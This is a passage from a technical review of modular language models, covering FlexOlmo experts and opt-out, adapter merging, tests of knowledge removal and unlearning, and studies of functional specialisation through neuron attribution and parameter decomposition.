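Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. It begins with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes this model and gives every layer two experts, both copied from the public feed-forward block. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains only the other expert, on 50 billion tokens of its own data. Every new expert therefore learns to work with the same public expert and attention layers, which makes it more likely to work with the other owners' experts too.

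The developers build the router in a similar way. Each new expert's router vector starts as the average embedding of 1,000 documents from the owner's data. The owner trains this vector along with the expert, while the public expert's vector stays frozen. To combine the experts, the developers stack their router vectors into one matrix, and the router scores tokens in the usual way.

The weakness of this scheme is that each expert has competed only against the public one. A maths expert might claim physics texts because it never had to compete with an expert in academic papers. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias bᵢ, so that an owner's expert outscores the public one only if

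rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

If the public expert scores 2.0 on a token and the maths expert 2.3, a bias of −0.5 lowers the maths expert's score to 1.8, which puts the public expert ahead. An optional last step tunes the router on public texts that resemble the owners' data.

The experiments used seven datasets, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts, as substitutes for private data. The table gives average scores from a smaller experiment with the public model and three added experts, one each for maths, code and educational text.

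| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Maths expert, the best single expert | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, experts trained without the frozen anchor | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts on all the data, same computation | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

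Training with the anchor matters most, since leaving it out lowers the score by 7.9 points. The comparison puts Branch-Train-MiX at a disadvantage, because the owners don't share their data and its final training could use only public data. With all seven added experts and a wider set of tests, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. The abstract gives the gain over the public model as 41%, but the averages in the two experiments give gains of 30% and 24%.

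### What opting out removes

When an owner withdraws a dataset from FlexOlmo, the dataset's expert and router vector are deleted. No other part of the model was trained on that data, so what remains is the same as if the owner had never taken part. Router tuning weakens this guarantee slightly, because a classifier trained on the private data chooses the public texts for tuning, and tuning on those texts changes every router vector. EMO can also run with a subset of its experts, but it offers no such guarantee because its experts all trained together.

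When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the score for writing news articles fell and other scores hardly changed. But most of the ability to write news did not depend on that expert. The public model, whose training data left out texts classified as news, scored 76.0 on the same test, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

The effect on memorised text is clearer. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly reproduced the original. At least one did for 1.6% of documents with a model trained directly on the maths data, and for 0.7% with FlexOlmo. The rate was 0.1% for a public model not trained on the dataset, probably because some openings allow only one natural continuation.

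### Separate post-training

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant by training it on example answers and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended FlexOlmo's approach to this stage in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They started with a finished 7-billion-parameter assistant and trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety, each alongside a frozen anchor expert.

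Freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 when training could also change the embeddings and output layer, which was necessary for new special tokens. Reinforcement learning on maths made no progress until the attention layers could change. Morrison and colleagues therefore let each expert's training change more of the shared layers at each stage. They then average the versions of those layers and train a router on 5% of the example answers from all four domains.

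The combined model averaged 49.1 over seven categories of tests. A single model retrained on all the post-training data averaged 47.8, and one that also repeated an earlier training stage on specialised texts averaged 50.5. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score changed by more than 1.9 points. This is good evidence that developers can upgrade one expert with little effect on the model's other abilities.

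Morrison and colleagues report no test of removing an expert. A clean removal would be harder than in FlexOlmo, because deleting the maths expert would leave the effects of its reinforcement learning in the averaged attention layers. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in another design. It recommends keeping the full average unless perfect unlearning is necessary, in which case it recommends updating the average as experts are removed.

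The results also show that an expert's function can be hard to predict from its training data. Training on tool-use examples alone raised the safety score from 51.3 to 73.2, although none were meant to teach safety. The chat score also fell from 48.9 to 21.9, so the model may have become worse at answering requests, including harmful ones.

In a second example, the maths expert and its anchor together scored 55.8 on maths. When the combined model could use only two experts per token, it scored 23.4, about the same as the original assistant. The router could have chosen that pair, but apparently it often didn't. With four experts per token, the score rose to 55.1. So although the developers knew which expert had learned maths, they didn't know which experts a maths answer would depend on.

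### Adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a much smaller add-on. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, as Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, write it:

W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A have a width of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers for that matrix, or 0.8% as many as W. Several adapters can go into one model by addition:

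W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + …

Within a single matrix, the corrections stay separate and their outputs are added together. But there is no router, so the medical adapter also acts on every line of code, and later non-linear layers mix the results.

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters, for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

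| Adapters | School maths problems (%) | Programming problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| All four at full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| All four at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 |

Interference between adapters probably explains only part of the loss, because some adapters lowered scores even when used alone. In a search over strengths, the maths adapter worked best on school maths problems at −0.5, which means subtracting it at half strength. The search used only 200 problems, and on the full test this setting did worse than adding all the adapters at half strength. Even so, it would be hard to predict from the adapter's name that subtracting it might help with maths.

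Interference also depends on how the adapters are trained and combined. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) limits how far an adapter may change the main directions of the original weights. Merging its adapters lowered scores by 5.4 points on average, compared with 20.2 for standard adapters. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) weights adapters separately for each input, so that irrelevant ones receive almost no weight, and concludes that destructive interference is "not a dominant effect" under this method. That is plausible, but the weighting then acts as a router, so interpreting the model also requires explaining why each adapter receives the weight it does.

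Liu and colleagues collected 958 public adapters for the same Llama model and merged selections of them with an adapter trained on the target task. Adapters chosen at random helped about as much as carefully selected ones, and so did adapters filled with random numbers. The researchers suggest that merging mostly acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting a small training set too closely. They did find real transfer when they trained adapters on closely related tasks. A better score after adding a medical adapter is therefore weak evidence that the model used the adapter's medical content, unless a random adapter fails to produce the same gain.

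The origin of a downloaded module can be uncertain. Aharon and colleagues checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters, and only 7.5% both matched the base model they were tested for and made more than a trivial change to it. One "code" adapter from their earlier search had almost no effect.

### One fact in two modules

FlexOlmo's developers know which dataset trained each expert. That doesn't establish which expert supplied a fact in a given answer, because two experts may have learned the same fact.

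Suppose the public web text and a hospital's records both include the fact that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and a user asks what causes scurvy. In one layer, the router gives the hospital's medical expert a weight of 0.6 and the public expert a weight of 0.4. At full weight, either expert's output would add 5 to the score for "C", so the medical expert adds 3 and the public expert adds 2.

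If the hospital withdraws, the router's weights must still add up to one, so the public expert's weight becomes 1. It now contributes the full 5, and the answer stays the same. We can compare this with a rare drug interaction that appears only in the hospital's data.

| | Medical expert adds | Public expert adds | Total | Total after deleting the medical expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in both datasets | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
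| Fact only in the hospital's data | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The medical expert adds 3 in both cases, and deleting it shows which fact the model can recall without it. But in the scurvy answer the public expert compensates for the deletion, which hides the medical expert's contribution. A researcher can avoid this problem with activation patching, by keeping the router's weights fixed and replacing the medical expert's output with its output on an unrelated question. If the replacement adds nothing to "C", the total drops from 5 to 2.

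A real model repeats this over dozens of layers, with shared attention in between, so other components may also compensate. None of these tests shows how the medical expert produces "C" from "scurvy".

FlexOlmo has no medical expert, but its scores on biomedical questions suggest a similar overlap. The public model scored 48.1, the expert in academic papers 52.0 and the full model 54.3. The maths expert also reached 50.7, so part of the improvement may come from answering questions better in general rather than from medical facts.

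### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Since other data may teach the same facts, the fairest comparison for a model with a module removed is a model that never trained on the module's data. FlexOlmo with a module removed matches such a model by design if its router is not tuned. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each feed-forward block for every restricted topic, and a text's topic label determines which module it trains. Some of the restricted text also trains the shared layers, so they had to measure how closely removing a module matches never training on its data.

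One experiment used children's stories and treated four kinds as restricted topics. The researchers scored each model by the share of ordinary training computation needed to reach the same loss. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the model scored 0.61 on those stories, while a model trained without them scored 0.65. Switching off the module was therefore about as thorough as leaving the data out. Both scores are far from zero because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict these stories from the others.

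Roland and colleagues also retrained each model briefly on the restricted topic, since an ability that is only suppressed tends to return quickly. In tests on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, their method resisted recovery of the ability about as well as leaving the data out of training, and better than unlearning, which adjusts a finished model's weights to suppress a subject.

Removing knowledge from a finished model is harder. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added eight experts to every layer of existing mixture-of-experts models and trained them to take over hazardous biology knowledge from the original experts. They then deleted the new experts. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5 on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing scores 25%.

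| Version of the model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 |
| Deleted, then unlearning on the remaining weights | 32.4 |
| Same, after further general training | 63.0 |
| General training with the new experts in place, then deletion | 42.8 |

Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the score above chance, but the effect was specific to those experts. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

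The unlearning step appeared to remove most of the rest. But general training brought the score back to 63.0%, even though the researchers had removed life-science material from the training data. Much of the knowledge must therefore have remained in the other weights. The paper emphasises the lower score of 42.8%, but reaching it requires the developer to keep the new experts in place during training and delete them afterwards. Someone who downloads a model without those experts can't do that, so 63.0% is a better guide to what further training might recover. This supports the conclusion of a survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), that stronger suppression does not by itself mean better removal.

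A low multiple-choice score can also be misleading. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes models that no longer chose the correct option but produced malformed text when asked the same question in open form. Such a model may have lost the ability to write a usable answer, whether or not it still has the knowledge. A convincing test of removal therefore needs open-ended questions on both the removed subject and unrelated subjects.

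## Functional divisions in models built without modules

To judge how much modular design adds, we need to know how far functions separate in a dense model without experts, adapters or named parts. If changing a few neurons in such a model impairs arithmetic but not grammar, then similarly selective damage in a modular model is weaker evidence that the design separates functions.

In an early study, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) sorted the neurons in each feed-forward block of T5, a trained dense model, into 16 groups without changing any weights. Neurons good at the same function, such as telling apart two senses of a word, tended to fall into the same groups. Disrupting 3% of the groups brought performance on a function close to random guessing. This shows that a function depends on certain neurons, but if those neurons form a functional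 module, disrupting them should also leave other functions intact.

### Four domains in six dense models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested both halves of that definition with 46 tasks in four domains: language (8), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Like MiCRo's modules, each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain, but the six models tested are ordinary dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

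Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and need different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for example, and "The key on the table" for "is". To find the neurons behind each answer, the researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that scores every neuron at once:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

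The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of change in the neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and a gradient of 0.5, scores (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. If later layers don't use the neuron's output, its gradient and score are both 0, however strongly it responds to plurals.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps sorted the tasks into nearly the same four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

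Measured as a share of one task's top neurons, the overlap is about 23% between two tasks from the same domain and about 6% between two from different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.1%, so the domains are far from fully separate. Tasks within a domain don't all use the same set of neurons either.

The researchers then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a second task, replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't.

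| Domain | Overlap within (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy loss within (%) | Accuracy loss in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant.

The size of the losses depends heavily on the intervention. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer, which is harsher than removing information. When Han and colleagues instead set each neuron to its average value in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 8.0% rather than 32.9%, and within physical reasoning 1.8% rather than 14.9%. Losses in other domains were about 0.6%, so the damage was still selective, but the model kept most of each ability. Either other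 neurons compensated or the tasks rely on many neurons outside the top 0.1%.

Those other neurons are much less specialised. With the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Interfering with that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B reduced performance by 43.0% within domains and 16.6% across them. The clear division therefore applies to the neurons that contribute most to each task, while a larger shared population also contributes.

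Neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, so the domains are not separated by layer. Only the language neurons are also common in early layers.

### Could the tasks create the pattern?

Tasks in one domain resemble each other, so the method might find the same domains in any model. Han and colleagues therefore ran it on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and can do only the language tasks. GPT-2 answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3 to 9% of pairs in each of the other domains. Chance is 25%, and GPT-2 fell below it in those domains because it usually chose the same answer for both prompts. Its overlap within domains was 2.67 times its overlap across them, but the ratio dropped to 1.57 when the researchers left out the language tasks. The large models had ratios of 3.5 to 5.9.

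This control makes it unlikely that the tasks alone produce the pattern. Han and colleagues also conclude that the modular organisation depends on being able to solve the tasks, but the evidence for this conclusion is weaker. A neuron scores highly only if it helps the model distinguish the two prompts. GPT-2 mostly failed to distinguish them on the reasoning tasks, so there was little to measure, however its neurons were organised.

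As a second control, the researchers tested whether the wording of the prompts could account for the domains. They measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, from simple word counts to a sentence encoder called SBERT, and ran the same clustering on the results. SBERT gave the highest agreement, 0.39, about half the figure for neurons. Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings gave only 0.04. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for similar wording. The effect was 0.38 to 0.47 in standardised units with the three simpler measures but only 0.14 with SBERT, so similarity in the prompts' meaning may explain a fair part of the overlap.

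Neither control directly accounts for the form of the answer. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Arithmetic answers are numbers, and seven of the nine physical tasks use one template with two worked examples. Some of the shared neurons may therefore be involved in preparing a type of answer, not in reasoning about the subject. The scores also leave out attention heads and all earlier tokens.

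Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation develops in language models because separate neurons keep different computations, and the training updates for each, from interfering with one another. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One explanation for specialisation in brains is that using few neurons saves energy, but this can't apply to language models because nothing in their loss penalises active neurons.

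### Directions instead of neurons

Counting neurons can also miss a division. Suppose two neurons have the activations a = s + m and b = s − m, where s depends on a sentence's syntax and m on its meaning. Each neuron responds to both properties, so removing either neuron would damage the processing of both. But a + b depends only on syntax and a − b only on meaning. Rotating the axes separates syntax from meaning here because their directions are at right angles. If instead a = s + m and b = m, the directions are 45 degrees apart, and only a transformation that also stretches the space can give each property its own axis.

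In October 2026, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* applied this idea to language models. Its method multiplies a model's vector h by a trained matrix Q and divides the result into three parts:

Qh = [syntax part, meaning part, remainder]

In the strictest version, Q can only reorder the neurons. In the second, it can rotate the space, and in the third, it can be any invertible matrix within a limit on stretching. The training data for Q was 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammar but different words. Training moves each sentence closer to its paraphrase in the meaning part and closer to the sentence with the same grammar in the syntax part.

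The test used 627 sentences from another dataset. In one version, the task was to find the sentence with matching grammar among 70 paraphrases. The score compares how well the two parts do this:

selectivity = (accuracy of syntax part − accuracy of meaning part) / accuracy of syntax part

If the syntax part finds the right sentence 80% of the time and the meaning part 8%, selectivity for syntax is 0.9. Selectivity for meaning is calculated the same way, with the roles reversed. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, counting only the nearest match.

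| What Q can do | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Any invertible transformation | 0.95 | 0.79 |

So the method found no division of GPT-2 XL's neurons that separated syntax from meaning, while learned directions separated them clearly. Neurons did somewhat better in the smaller Pythia 410M, with 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning. The researchers note that paraphrases often share words, which makes the result for meaning less surprising than the one for syntax.

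The transformation may itself create some of this separation. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 numbers, so an unrestricted Q has 2.56 million adjustable values, but it was fitted to only 3,900 sentences. The test on new sentences rules out simple memorisation. However, if separate probes can decode syntax and meaning from the vectors, a linear transformation can usually put the probes' outputs in separate coordinates, whether or not the model ever uses them separately.

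An experiment with small recurrent networks in the same paper shows that this can happen. The networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. A single direction predicted the motion signal well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing larger learned subspaces had a greater effect. When the one for motion was removed, accuracy fell from 87% to 51% on motion but only from 87% to 84% on colour.

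Other controls show that a flexible transformation can't create a division where none exists. In the recurrent networks, random transformations with the same amount of stretching and transformations trained on shuffled targets both produced almost no selective damage. In an image model, training on random labels produced almost no separation. The method also failed to separate the content of an image from its category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category.

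All of these controls used recurrent networks or image models, and the only ablations were in recurrent networks. For GPT-2 XL, the evidence therefore shows only that syntax and meaning can be read separately. Testing whether the model also processes them separately would require an ablation, which the researchers name as a next step for their vision and language models.

### Looking for parts in the weights

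Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a model's weights, rather than in the activations that neurons and directions describe. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed it because a network's mechanisms may not correspond to its neurons, attention heads or layers. For example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, but that knowledge could still be a single direction in the space of all its weights. The method looks for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. It recovered known mechanisms, including some that spanned layers, but only in toy models.

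In May 2026, the company Goodfire published a successor that works on a whole language model, though a small one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break each weight matrix into many simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. If v · x is 2 for an input x, the piece adds 2u to the output. If x is at right angles to v, the piece adds nothing. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows superposition.

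A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token. The model's output should stay nearly the same when the researchers remove any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly. During training, an adversarial search looks for the most damaging combination. This requirement is much stricter than testing only the removal of all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the score, so both count as important. The requirement also accounts for compensation, because two pieces that can replace each other can't both count as unimportant.

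The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, and the decomposition covered the 28 million outside the embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces stayed in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to forms of "to be". When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, in contrast, used more features when they had larger dictionaries. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just divide a model as finely as it can.

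Most pieces in the attention blocks spanned several heads. In one layer, a single pair of pieces produced much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Researchers usually credit this behaviour to a "previous-token head", so treating each head as a unit would split one mechanism into parts. Another pair, which detects phrases such as "it is", was mainly in one head. Pieces can span heads because the heads' weights share a matrix, but they can't span layers because each piece belongs to only one matrix. Joining pieces across layers takes a further clustering step, which the study rarely used.

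The decomposition is also only approximately faithful. With just the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. Its output held up reasonably well against 20 steps of adversarial search, but 160 steps ruined it. The strict rule therefore does not fully hold, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

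Larger models are harder to decompose. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses. They therefore tie each piece of the decomposition to a feature of the model's activations, much like a feature in a sparse autoencoder. They also train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

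By decomposing weights in several layers, they recovered steps of a circuit that earlier research had identified, such as detecting a repeated name. Their comparison with Goodfire's method was narrower, covering only one matrix in each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model received four examples on which one piece was active and one on which another piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% with Goodfire's, which is the rate expected by chance. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing method, but it suggests that Goodfire's results may not carry over easily to larger models. The newer method's pieces are easier to describe partly because it drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, but this also leaves less reason to regard them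 as the model's actual mechanisms.

### Are designed boundaries still useful?

Han and colleagues found about ten times as much damage within a domain as outside it in models built without modules. Selective damage after deleting a named module therefore doesn't show that the design caused the separation. Golechha and colleagues' control supports this conclusion, since some of its arbitrary blocks also specialised. A fair test would compare deleting the module with deleting an equally large set of neurons, chosen by attribution, in a dense model trained on the same data.

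A model's designed boundaries can also fail to match its functional divisions. Goodfire's attention pieces span multiple heads, and Zhou and colleagues' neuron sets span multiple experts, although some experts hold far more than their share of the neurons. If a function spans several components, explaining one of them explains only part of the function.

Designed boundaries can still be useful, because natural divisions take a lot of work to find. Han and colleagues wrote or collected almost 50,000 pairs of prompts, and they could find only the domains for which they had tasks. Goodfire decomposed a small model, and Kimi K3 has about 40,000 times as many parameters. By contrast, researchers already know where a vision encoder or a FlexOlmo expert is, and they can delete it without searching for its neurons.

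A boundary could also make decomposition require less computation, since researchers could start with the weights of one module, but Kimi K3's vision encoder alone is six times the size of Goodfire's whole model. The reduction would also depend on the function staying inside the module. In the vision-language models that Takishita and colleagues tested, however, the language model rebuilt much of the visual context that the encoder had lost.
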